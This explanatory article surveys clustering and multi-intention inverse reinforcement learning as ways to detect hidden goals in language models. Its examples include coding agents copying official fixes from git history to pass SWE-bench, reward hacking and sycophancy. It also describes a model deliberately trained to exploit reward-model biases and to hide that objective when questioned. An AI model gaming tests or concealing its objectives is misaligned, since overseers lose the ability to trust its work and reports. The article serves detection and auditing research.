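# Clustering model responses and activations to find hidden goals

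## What is grouped, and how groups are checked against labels

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train most of these models further by rewarding good answers, so that they can serve as assistants or as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Two answers from such a model can look alike but have quite different causes. For example, a model may solve a coding exercise by working through the problem or by copying an answer from the project's files. A *hidden goal*, or *latent objective*, is an aim that explains a model's behaviour but appears in neither its output nor its instructions.

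Several research teams have worked on this problem by *clustering*. They use an algorithm to group a model's responses, or numbers computed inside the model, by similarity, without specifying the groups in advance. They then check the groups against something they already know about the responses. The approach has no settled name, and projects differ a good deal in what they cluster.

The usual alternative to clustering is to test for a specific behaviour. For example, an evaluator who suspects that a model flatters its users can write prompts that invite flattery and count how often it appears. This works for suspicions the evaluator already has, but it doesn't cover goals that nobody thought of. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which coding agents must repair known software faults. Some agents ran git log, a command that lists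 a project's recorded changes, found the official repair there and copied it. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to assess such an action, the model judged it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it the report on this loophole, which more or less told it what to look for.

Clustering groups responses or activations before anyone decides what each group is. The groups come unlabelled, so someone still has to read them. Zhong and colleagues concede that a misbehaviour that appears in only a few runs may not form a visible group. This limitation matters because ordinary testing is also likely to miss a goal that surfaces rarely.

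### Behaviour, strategy, motive and goal

Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan with an arithmetic mistake in the sales forecast, and the assistant replies that the plan looks strong. The *behaviour*, which anyone can see in the reply, is agreeing with the user and leaving out the mistake. The *strategy* is how the assistant does this, here by praising the market research at length and never discussing the forecast. The *motive* is whatever led the assistant to agree in this particular reply, perhaps a learned tendency to avoid friction or to win approval. A *goal* extends beyond a single conversation. If training has left the model with the aim of getting high ratings, that aim could produce praise here, needless length in an answer about history and an invented citation in an answer about medicine. There may also be no goal behind the reply, since the model may simply have missed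 the mistake.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate. They proposed three motives that might explain the same agreement, and found that the three separate cleanly inside the model. They warn that this separation "may reflect statistical and distributional regularities of the situation text" rather than anything like a real motivation.

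A *known behavioural label* records what a response does or how it came about, and is obtained independently of the clustering. Most labels in this work describe behaviours, such as editing a test file or switching to a wrong answer when a hint changed. The labels that Jain and colleagues use record which instruction the model received, although they sound like motives. A perfect match between a cluster and its label therefore nearly always identifies a behaviour. Inferring a goal takes further evidence, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour.

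Clustering can be used to support three separate claims: that a group exists in the data, that it matches a known behaviour, and that it reflects a goal. Someone who has shown one can easily assume the next without noticing.

### From responses to groups

The items to be grouped can be whole responses or other units. Zhong and colleagues group single actions by coding agents, such as one command and its result. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) groups problems paired with the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The paper targets *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

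The way researchers collect items can introduce a *confound*, a property such as topic, prompt wording or style that varies with the label and can produce the clusters by itself. If all the dishonest answers were about geometry and all the honest ones about algebra, clusters based only on subject would appear to separate honest from dishonest answers. Jain and colleagues ran the same 948 social situations under each of four instructions, which rules out topic as an explanation but not the wording of the instructions, since that differed across the four.

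Each item then needs a representation as a *vector*, a list of numbers, so that an algorithm can measure how far apart two items are. One option is an *embedding*, a vector that represents the meaning of a text and that a separate model usually computes. Texts with similar meanings get nearby embeddings. The weakness follows directly: two responses that read alike will lie close together whatever produced them. Embeddings also pick up vocabulary that has nothing to do with the question. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite every action first, in about ten words on what the agent did and about ten on why, leaving out file names and the like. Otherwise actions would tend to group by software project. (The line on why is a guess by the summarising model, and any group built on it inherits the guess.)

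A second option is an *activation*, the vector of numbers that a model computes internally at a given layer, or stage of processing, while it handles a text. Activations can differ even when the words are the same, so they may help reveal hidden causes. They also contain all the other information the model computes about the text. In the sycophancy experiment, the raw activations for one situation under two different instructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction, and the situation accounted for most of the variation. To isolate the remaining variation, Jain and colleagues subtracted from each activation the activation for the same situation under a neutral instruction.

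Wang and colleagues instead use a *gradient*, a list of how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would have to change to make a given response more likely. They hypothesize that a response that exploits a loophole has a gradient that points in a different direction from the gradient of one that solves the problem, even when the two read equally well. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so they compute it only for small add-on components at five layers and then compress the result to 1,024 numbers.

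Compression of this kind, called dimension reduction, is a common step before clustering. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the items vary most. The method t-SNE draws a flat map that keeps close neighbours close, but it makes the distances between far-apart groups hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues use t-SNE to reduce embeddings from 3,072 numbers to two. They also tried four alternatives, but judged the t-SNE maps the easiest to interpret. Every such method discards some information, and the feature that varies most in the data may be irrelevant.

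A clustering algorithm outputs only "cluster 1" and "cluster 2", so someone has to interpret and name the clusters before comparing them with labels. Wang and colleagues have a strong language model judge the 16 items nearest the centre of each cluster, then apply the verdict to every other member.

### Three clustering algorithms

*K-means* requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, k, beforehand. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. The result depends on where the centres start, so analysts usually run it several times. Every item is assigned to a cluster, even if it fits poorly.

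*Hierarchical clustering*, in its usual bottom-up form, starts with every item as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until only one is left. Under Ward's criterion, a common choice, each step makes the merge that least increases the spread within clusters. The merges form a tree, which the analyst can cut at different heights to get more or fewer clusters. The algorithm keeps a table of distances between all pairs of items, so memory limits how many items it can handle. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, clustered activations for individual words and found that 500 gigabytes of memory was enough for only 220,000 to 250,000 of them, while k-means handled their full datasets.

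*HDBSCAN* groups items that lie in dense regions and treats the sparse areas between them as borders. It requires a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters, and it can leave items unassigned. This may suit odd behaviour, which often doesn't fit any group, but leaving an item unassigned doesn't explain it. Tight groups smaller than the minimum size are also left unassigned, mixed in with the isolated items.

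These differences matter for hidden goals because the interesting group is probably small. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so if nearly all items are of one type, it will often split that type in two before it isolates the rest. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when the hacks were the large group. On mathematics problems, their detector worked tolerably well while reward hacking was spreading through the model's answers, but its F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.16 between two training checkpoints, as hacks came to exceed 90% of the responses. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that really are hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flags; 1 is perfect.) They attribute the fall to the algorithm's tendency to form groups of similar size.

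### Where the labels come from

The strongest labels come from *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a known undesired behaviour or objective so that they can test detection methods on them. Unlike most labels, these can specify a goal. However, training may instil something slightly different from what the researchers intended, and some of a model organism's responses may be unrelated to the planted goal.

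Setting the label by prompt takes less work. Jain and colleagues instruct the model to play a role, such as a person who is anxious about conflict, and label the result with that role. The label is certain to match the instruction the model received, but it can't be used to determine whether the clusters reflect a way of agreeing or only the presence of different instructions in the input.

A counterfactual test changes one thing in the input and records whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues plant the correct answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as an identification number. They label the response honest if the model still solves the problem when the planted number is wrong, and a hack if it succeeds only when the number is right. This test gets closer to the cause of an answer than reading the response could, but it shows that the model depends on a hint, which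 is still a behaviour.

Rules are a blunter way to label responses. To measure how quickly their tool leads a reviewer to a real problem, Zhong and colleagues wrote patterns that match clear-cut offences, such as changing a test file or copying the solution from a project's history. Such rules give the same result every time, but they miss any variant their author did not foresee.

When no rule can assign the labels, researchers often use a model judge. For multiple-choice logic problems, where a model can pick the right option by luck or habit, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 decide whether the written reasoning supported the answer. Model judges have their own blind spots, as the git log episode showed. Human reading is the remaining source of labels and usually the most trusted, but it often happens after the clustering. A person opens a group, reads a dozen items and says what they have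 in common. This works well for naming a cluster but isn't an independent check on it, because the reader already knows which items the algorithm put together.

Wang and colleagues' comparison on programming problems shows how much the source of a label matters. The judge, GPT-5.3, read the 16 central items of the cluster labelled honest, and at most checkpoints it called all of them honest. The counterfactual test found that 55% to 59% of that cluster was honest, compared with 9% or 10% of the other cluster. The judge had therefore correctly identified the more honest cluster, which was enough for their purpose, but by the counterfactual test nearly half the members of that cluster were not honest.

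### Scoring the agreement

*Purity* is the simplest score. Take the commonest label in each cluster, count the items that carry it, add up the counts and divide by the total. Suppose there are ten responses, six with label A and four with label B, and an algorithm sorts them like this:

| | Label A | Label B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

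The purity is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.80, which is only 0.20 higher than the 0.60 we would get by labeling all ten responses A without clustering.

The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) corrects for this. It works with pairs of items and asks whether two items that share a cluster also share a label. Write $n_{ij}$ for the number of items in cluster $i$ with label $j$, $a_i$ for the size of cluster $i$, $b_j$ for the number of items with label $j$, and $n$ for the total. A group of $m$ items contains $\binom{m}{2} = m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Then

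$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

where $E$ is the number of matching pairs one would expect if the items were dealt at random into clusters of the same sizes. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, about 0 means chance, and negative values are possible.

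In the example, 10 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 13 pairs share both a cluster and a label. Of all 45 pairs, 15 + 6 = 21 share a cluster and 21 share a label, so $E$ = 21 × 21/45 = 9.8. The clustering that scored 0.80 therefore has an ARI of (13 − 9.8)/(21 − 9.8) = 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The gap gets worse when the behaviour of interest is rare. If 1,000 responses, ten of them driven by a hidden goal, are all put in a single cluster, purity is 0.99 even though the clustering has found nothing. The ARI is 0, because the number of matching pairs is exactly the number expected by chance. Suppose a better algorithm separates out a cluster of 20 that contains all ten responses of interest and ten ordinary ones. A reviewer who opened that cluster would find the hidden goal behind half of its responses, which would be very useful in practice. Purity is still 0.99,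 but the ARI rises to 0.66.

ARI falls when an algorithm splits one label across several clusters, even if no cluster mixes labels. Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten responses, an algorithm puts the four Bs in one cluster and splits the six As into two clusters of three. Purity is 1, but ARI is only 0.59, because many pairs of As are now in different clusters. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Hawasly and colleagues point out that a human category may contain real sub-classes, as adverbs divide into those of time, manner and place. Similarly, one hidden goal that leads to several behaviours could produce sensible clusters with a low ARI against the goal label.

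Their solution is to report two numbers. *Alignment* is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words belong to one human category, which makes it a strict measure related to purity. *Coverage* is the share of human categories that have at least one such cluster. On parts of speech, with the same data, k-means reached an alignment of 60.2%, compared with 47.8% for hierarchical clustering, and both covered 60% of the categories. Coverage is useful when the target is rare, because an algorithm can produce very clean clusters of common behaviour and none of the behaviour being sought.

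*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) measures how much one can learn about an item's label from its cluster, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is usually defined as $2I(C;L)/(H(C)+H(L))$, where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the clusters $C$ or the labels $L$, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. NMI is 0.26 for the table above, 0 for the single cluster of 1,000, and 0.76 for the split into three clean clusters. Unlike ARI, it is not corrected for chance, so it tends to rise with the number of clusters.

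Unlike all of these, the *silhouette* score needs no labels. For each item, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all items. Values near 1 mean tight clusters far apart, and values near 0 mean clusters that overlap. The silhouette measures only whether the groups exist, so it can be low when the label-based scores are high, and high when they are low. At layer 18 of the model that Jain and colleagues studied, k-means recovered the four instructions without error, an ARI of 1, but the silhouette was only 0.365 because the groups, though distinct, were not far apart relative to their own spread. Conversely, responses about cooking and responses about tax law could form tight clusters that have nothing to do with any label of interest.

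### Choosing k or the layer with the labels in view

Clustering is supposed to work without labels, but an analyst first has to choose the layer, the representation, the algorithm and the number of clusters, k. If the analyst tries many combinations, scores each against the labels and reports the best, they have used the labels to choose the clustering.

Part of the harm comes from chance. Randomly splitting the ten responses from the table into groups of six and four gives an ARI of 0.29 or higher in 40 of the 210 possible splits, or 19% of the time. The best of six unrelated random splits, such as one for each of six layers, has a 72% chance of reaching at least 0.29. Real layers resemble one another, so the true inflation would be smaller, and with thousands of responses this effect of chance mostly disappears.

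A large set of responses contains many real groupings, by topic, tone, length and so on, and a search guided by labels will pick whichever one happens to match, even with more data. A high score then shows that someone who already knows the distinction can find it in the data, but not that someone would have found it without labels, which don't exist for a goal nobody has thought of.

The full results in Jain and colleagues show how much agreement with the labels can depend on the layer chosen. With three instructions and the neutral one to recover, HDBSCAN scores an ARI of 1.000 at layer 18 and 0.714 at layer 22. Spectral clustering, which cuts a network of nearest neighbours into pieces, scores 0.751 at layer 18 and 1.000 at layer 22. K-means scores 1.000 at both. An analyst free to choose the layer separately for each algorithm could report perfect agreement for all three. Jain and colleagues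 print the whole grid, so a reader can see that the k-means result is the most robust.

Choosing k, the number of clusters, has the same problem. On one set of mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.75 with two clusters, 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four. They use two throughout for simplicity, but note that the best setting changes from one checkpoint to the next. Two is a natural choice for separating hacks from other responses, but someone looking for unknown goals doesn't know how many there are. Researchers can choose k from the data alone, for example by taking the k with the best silhouette score, or by looking for the "elbow" where adding clusters stops reducing the spread by much. Hawasly and colleagues set k at 600 partly because earlier work on the same kind of data had found that neither method gave consistent answers.

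HDBSCAN doesn't require choosing the number of clusters, k, in advance, but it does require a minimum cluster size, which is also hard to choose. When Zhong and colleagues compared it with their own tool, they tuned this setting on the labels and said that the resulting scores were an upper bound on HDBSCAN's performance in practice. The best values on their three datasets were 128, 256 and 2, which would be hard to guess without labels.

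An analyst can choose layers without using labels. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the previous layer. The analyst can also make every choice using one part of the labelled data and report the score on another part, so that lucky choices don't inflate the score. But labels still guide those choices, and the result carries over to an unknown goal only if that goal shows up at the same layer and scale as the known one.

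## Grouping demonstrations by the reward they pursue

There is no agreed definition of a language model's goal, so it is hard to say exactly what would make a grouping by goal correct. *Reinforcement learning*, an older branch of machine learning, defines the goal as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. A designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that gets a high total. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Two demonstrations belong in the same group if the same reward function produced both.

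Each demonstration, such as one drive across town, is a *trajectory*, a record of the situations (or *states*) an agent passed through and the action it took in each. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each available action in each state.

Most early methods assumed that a single reward function lay behind all the trajectories. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) dropped that assumption. One of its motivating cases was surveillance in a train station, where some people buy tickets and go to their trains while others wait to meet a passenger. Such behaviour is easy to record, but the recordings aren't labelled with what each person wanted.

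### The mixture model

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that each trajectory comes from one of K unknown reward functions. The analyst supplies a list of features, such as "this square is a puddle", and each reward function is a set of weights $\theta_k$ on those features. Given the weights and a model of how the environment responds to actions, one can calculate $Q_{\theta_k}(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then chooses better actions more often, but not always:

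$$\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_{\theta_k}(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_{\theta_k}(s,a')}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If $\rho_k$ is the share of trajectories that come from reward $k$, the likelihood of a trajectory $\xi$ is

$$p(\xi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi}\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)$$

leaving out the environment's own randomness, which is the same under every reward.

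If we knew which trajectories shared a reward, we could fit the weights, and if we knew the weights, we could sort the trajectories. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) handles this circularity by starting from random weights and alternating between the two. The expectation step computes the probability $z_{ik}$ that trajectory $i$ came from reward $k$:

$$z_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)}{\sum_{j}\rho_j\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_{\theta_j}(a\mid s)}$$

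The maximisation step then sets each share $\rho_k$ to the average of $z_{ik}$ over all trajectories and refits each set of weights by inverse reinforcement learning, with trajectory $i$ counting in proportion to $z_{ik}$. K-means alternates similarly, but it assigns each item wholly to one cluster and measures distance instead of how well a reward explains the choices.

Suppose a trajectory contains three choices. Their probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 under reward 1, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 under reward 2. Multiplying them gives 0.128 for reward 1 and 0.032 for reward 2. If the two rewards are equally common, the trajectory belongs to reward 1 with probability 0.128/(0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. In the next maximisation step, it counts 0.8 towards the weights of reward 1 and 0.2 towards those of reward 2.

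The shares matter a good deal when there is little evidence. If only a tenth of trajectories come from reward 1, the same three choices give it a probability of 0.31. Two further choices that each favour reward 1 by 0.8 to 0.2 would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability to 0.88. The model therefore needs longer trajectories or more distinctive choices to assign a trajectory to a rare goal with confidence.

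### The first experiments

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the clustering on a five-by-five grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert always avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The data were five trajectories from the first expert and seven from the second. The researchers allowed five clusters, and the algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies. They matched the clusters to the experts by hand and reported that the clear trajectories went to the right expert, while ambiguous ones were shared between clusters. One path from the expert who ignored puddles could have come from either, and after the first round EM gave it a probability of 0.3 of belonging to the expert who avoided them. This seems right, since someone who ignores puddles will sometimes miss them anyway.

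The second test used a simulated highway. A human drove in four styles, which differed in whether the driver avoided or sought collisions and in whether leaving the road mattered. After clustering these drives, the algorithm saw a new drive in one of the styles (no collisions, indifferent to leaving the road) and had to learn to drive by the same preferences. It earned more reward than either a learner that saw only the new drive or one that treated all the drives as coming from a single expert. The comparison shows that the groups were useful, but it doesn't measure how well they matched the four styles.

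### How many rewards?

Like k-means, EM needs the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed K with a *Dirichlet process*, a probability model that always leaves room for another cluster. Suppose there are $M$ trajectories and we want to place one of them, given where the others are. Before looking at its choices, the model gives these probabilities:

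$$P(\text{existing cluster }k)=\frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new cluster})=\frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

Here $M_k$ is the number of other trajectories in cluster $k$, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how readily new clusters form. With $\alpha = 1$ and eleven other trajectories split six and five, the probability is 0.50 for the larger cluster, 0.42 for the smaller and 0.08 for a new one. The algorithm draws a proposed cluster from these probabilities. If the cluster is new, it also draws a reward function for it at random. It tends to accept the move if the proposed reward explains the trajectory better than the current one. After many rounds, the number of occupied clusters estimates the number of rewards.

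Choi and Kim tested this on their own highway simulation, with three drivers who preferred different lanes and speeds, one of whom tried to hit other cars. They scored the clusters by NMI and measured how much value, under the true reward, is lost by acting on the learned one. The figures are averages over ten sets of nine trajectories.

| Method | Clusters found | NMI | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
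| EM, at most 3 clusters | 2.2 | 0.74 | 4.53 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 3.3 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| No clustering, one reward per trajectory | – | – | 0.52 |

Surprisingly, EM did worst when it had the correct number of clusters, three. It often merged two drivers early and never separated them. With the extra clusters in the second row, it could recover from this mistake. The merged groups were also much worse than no grouping at all, because a reward fitted to two conflicting drivers doesn't describe either of them.

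Choi and Kim also recorded people playing a version of the video game *Mario Bros.* in four styles, with three games in each style. The Dirichlet process found five clusters. It grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert player's and split the enemy killer's games across two clusters. Calculated from the assignments that Choi and Kim print, its purity is 0.92 and its ARI is 0.63. EM with up to eight clusters, restarted 100 times, gets 0.67 and 0.33. Unlike clusters of embeddings or activations, each cluster also came with a reward that a person could read. The coin collector's reward had a weight of 1.00 for collecting a coin and −0.81 for killing an enemy.

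Later versions replace the weighted list of features with a neural network, which can represent rewards that depend on combinations of features. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) does this for radar behaviour while keeping the EM mixture. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combines neural networks with the Dirichlet process. All the rewards share one network that turns the raw features into more useful ones, and each reward adds a small part of its own. On simulated grids with three complicated rewards, this method lost less value than either of the two earlier methods.

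They also varied $\alpha$. Higher values produced more rewards, and performance was best between 0.5 and 1. So the analyst no longer chooses K directly but still chooses a number that influences it, much as HDBSCAN users set a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. The researchers could tell which setting was best because they had written the true rewards themselves.

### Clustering first and fitting rewards afterwards

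EM often settles on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) gives it a better starting point. It represents each trajectory as a single vector, the discounted sum of its features, and clusters those vectors with an ordinary algorithm such as k-means. It then fits a reward to each cluster and uses EM to refine the result. This method is the closest in this literature to what people do with language models.

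They prove that this works under a separation condition. Most trajectories that an expert can produce must be typical of that expert, and the typical ones must lie close together. Any typical trajectory must also point in a direction that separates its own group from the other experts' trajectories by a clear margin. A minority of trajectories may be ambiguous, within limits. The proof also assumes that the clustering algorithm gets most trajectories right. The starting point is then "near-optimal", meaning that the next round of EM would hardly change the assignments. This guarantee tightens as the margin grows, but the rewards found could still be wrong.

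Their main test therefore uses known rewards. In ElementWorld, an agent crosses a grid from bottom to top through lanes of materials such as water, dirt and grass. Each of three simulated experts loses 1 point per step on its preferred material and 10 points per step on the others. A tenth of moves don't go where the expert intended. Snoswell and colleagues generated 100 such worlds, with 100 demonstrations in each.

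| Method | Rounds of EM | Misfit to new data | Clustering error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM from clusters | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| EM from random start | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Correct labels supplied | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Lower is better on all three measures. The misfit is the negative log-likelihood. The clustering error is an information-based score, corrected for chance, where 0 is perfect. To get the reward error, the researchers pair the learned rewards with the true ones in the most favourable way and measure the value lost in each pair.

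Starting from clusters did about as well as having the labels. The first two rows would worry me if I had only the third column to go by. The two solutions fit the data almost equally well, with differences well inside the margin of error, yet one has nearly twice the reward error of the other.

 Without the true rewards to compare against, an analyst would have had little basis for choosing between them.

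In further tests, the method also worked when some experts were rarer than others, correctly giving the rarer ones less weight. However, the vectors it clustered were sums of the same features that made up the rewards, so a difference in reward was likely to produce a distance between vectors. Work on language models lacks this advantage, because embeddings of responses may not reflect differences in reward.

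Snoswell and colleagues then applied their method to GPS records of taxis in Porto, on a map of 292,604 road segments, where the true rewards are unknown. They used a separate clustering step to estimate the number of groups, which came to about three. They concluded that 85% to 90% of drivers shared a preference for higher speed limits, and that most liked to drive through the suburbs to the north and west, possibly because a big ring road runs there. Preferring the suburbs and preferring the ring road are different objectives, but they would lead a driver to take the same streets. The researchers also found that these data substantially violated their separation condition. The groups may well be real driving styles, but the evidence for them is that the fitted rewards look sensible.

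### Different rewards, same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell called the underlying problem degeneracy, meaning that any given policy is optimal under many different reward functions. In the extreme case, the reward is always zero and every policy is optimal.

Consider a corridor of five squares. An agent starts in the middle, and the square at the right-hand end holds both a coin and a door. Every move costs 1 point, and the trip ends at the right-hand square. Here are three possible rewards:

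- The *coin* reward pays 10 for reaching the coin.
- The *door* reward pays 10 for reaching the door.
- The *progress* reward pays 4 for stepping right from the middle, takes the 4 back if the agent returns, and pays 6 at the right-hand end.

All three lead the agent to walk right, with the same probability of a mistake at each square. Any given trajectory therefore has the same likelihood under all three, so the expectation step returns the shares it started with. If half the agents wanted the coin and half wanted the door, no amount of data from this corridor would separate the two groups.

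Moving the coin to the left-hand end separates the coin reward from the door reward at once. It does nothing to separate the door reward from the progress reward, because the extra payments always cancel out by the end of the trip. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists among the transformations that matter for this problem. One assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

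$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. In the corridor $\gamma$ is 1, and the potential is 4 on the square just right of the middle and 0 elsewhere. One could reasonably say that the door and progress rewards are the same goal with different bookkeeping. The coin and the door are different goals by any standard.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts how much freedom such transformations leave. On a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a reward that depends on the square, the move and the next square consists of 2,500 numbers. Potential shaping and shifting reward between a move's possible outcomes without changing the average can together vary the reward along 2,425 of those 2,500 dimensions. Most of this freedom is harmless, since only the average reward for each move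 from each square affects choices. But those 100 averages can still vary along 25 dimensions.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show that one can narrow it down by observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to more general states and actions, for agents whose choices include some randomness. In a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the agent never reaches, and the latter are the main concern when looking for hidden goals.

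The clustering methods still return a single reward per group, so they need a way to choose among rewards that explain the behavior equally well. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues choose the weights that make the observed actions most probable. Given a single path that reached the goal without touching a puddle, their algorithm ranked puddles below dry ground, although the path was also one of many shortest routes and the expert might have missed the puddles by luck. The list of features also affects the choice. If it includes doors but not coins, the algorithm can only return a reward for reaching the door.

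The distance between two rewards also depends on what counts as a difference. The reward error that Snoswell and colleagues use is zero for any two rewards with the same optimal policies, so it would treat coin and door as identical in the first corridor. It is also asymmetric. If the true reward is the same everywhere, acting on a wrong guess loses no reward, but if the true reward is the coin, acting on a guess that everything is equal loses a lot. Other measures, such as the one in *Quantifying differences in reward functions* (Gleave and colleagues, 2020), compare rewards directly, without working out a policy for each. Snoswell and colleagues think such measures could replace theirs in the pairing step, but doubt that a symmetrical distance suits comparing a guess with the truth.

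### What carries over to language models

So even in this well-defined setting, a group of trajectories corresponds to a class of objectives that lead to the same choices in the situations observed. Knowing the class is enough to predict what the agent will do in similar situations, but it may not help in a new one, where objectives in the class can lead to different choices.

Language model responses fit the assumptions badly. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next word, almost no state occurs twice, and there are too many possible continuations to calculate future rewards over all of them. When the model talks to a user or runs commands, nobody has an exact model of how the environment will respond either. Responses to different prompts also differ mainly because the prompts differ, whereas every trajectory in the puddle grid faced the same task, so differences between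 trajectories reflected preferences or chance.

The features are a bigger obstacle, because listing everything a model's goals might depend on is most of the work of finding those goals. Using a neural network for the reward loosens the restrictions on its form, but the network still needs a description of each state that includes whatever the goal concerns.

The methods also assume that an agent pursues its reward reasonably well and that, as Choi and Kim state, the reward stays fixed within a trajectory. Language models may violate both assumptions, since a wrong answer may be a plain mistake, and a single response may start by solving the problem and end by seeking approval. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, makes some progress on the second problem by splitting trajectories into stretches that can each follow a different reward. On one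 dataset from students and three from hospitals, this produced better policies than methods that do not let the reward change. Better policies do not prove that the inferred rewards are the true ones, and the students and doctors had aims of some kind, which may not be the case for a language model.

The ambiguity between rewards applies fully here, and equally to attempts to infer a model's objectives from successive training checkpoints. A model whose goal is to help users and one whose goal is high ratings will give the same answer whenever the most helpful answer is also the one users rate highest. As with the coin and the door, clustering the answers to these prompts cannot distinguish the two models. Clustering their activations might, if the models represent their goals internally. Otherwise, researchers have to find prompts where the most helpful answer is not the one users rate highest.

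## One planted objective behind many behaviours

Prompts that separate two goals are much easier to find if you already know the goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) knew the goal because they had trained a model at Anthropic to give whatever answer it believed would score highest, even when a different answer would be better for users. They then asked researchers who knew nothing about the training to work out what was wrong with the model.

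Much of a chatbot's training depends on a *reward model*, a second model that imitates how human judges score answers. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot could learn to exploit if it knew what they were. To create this situation, the team invented 52 errors, or biases. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate and mark down medical answers that tell people to see a doctor. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on articles, abstracts and company memos, written by a language model, that presented these biases as real findings. They then used example responses and reinforcement learning to make Haiku exploit 47 of the biases, and held out the other five. They also trained it not to reveal any of this when questioned.

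The five held-out behaviours were leaving climate change out of environmental discussions, using a colour word in Spanish, complimenting the user in Chinese, telling people with legal questions to call 911, and ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. The model had been trained on text claiming that reward models score these behaviours highly, but the team had tried to keep examples of them out of the later training. If the model had merely picked up 47 habits, nothing would lead it to start doing the other five.

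The original Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the held-out behaviours in about 17% of the responses where they could apply, and the trained model's rate was 28 percentage points higher. A control model that went through the later training without reading the documents reached only 20%. In a second test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a liking for blocks of code. The model was more likely to follow the new bias when the article attributed it to reward models rather than to, say, mathematicians or academic reviewers.

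The evidence is imperfect because the control model also improved somewhat on the second test, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also found that a few training examples contained held-out behaviours by mistake. A version trained without those examples still generalised, but reinforcement learning could have rewarded a held-out behaviour that happened to appear alongside a trained one.

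Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from its training. This definition requires more than a list of behaviours, but it does not specify whether or how the model represents the objective internally.

### The auditing game

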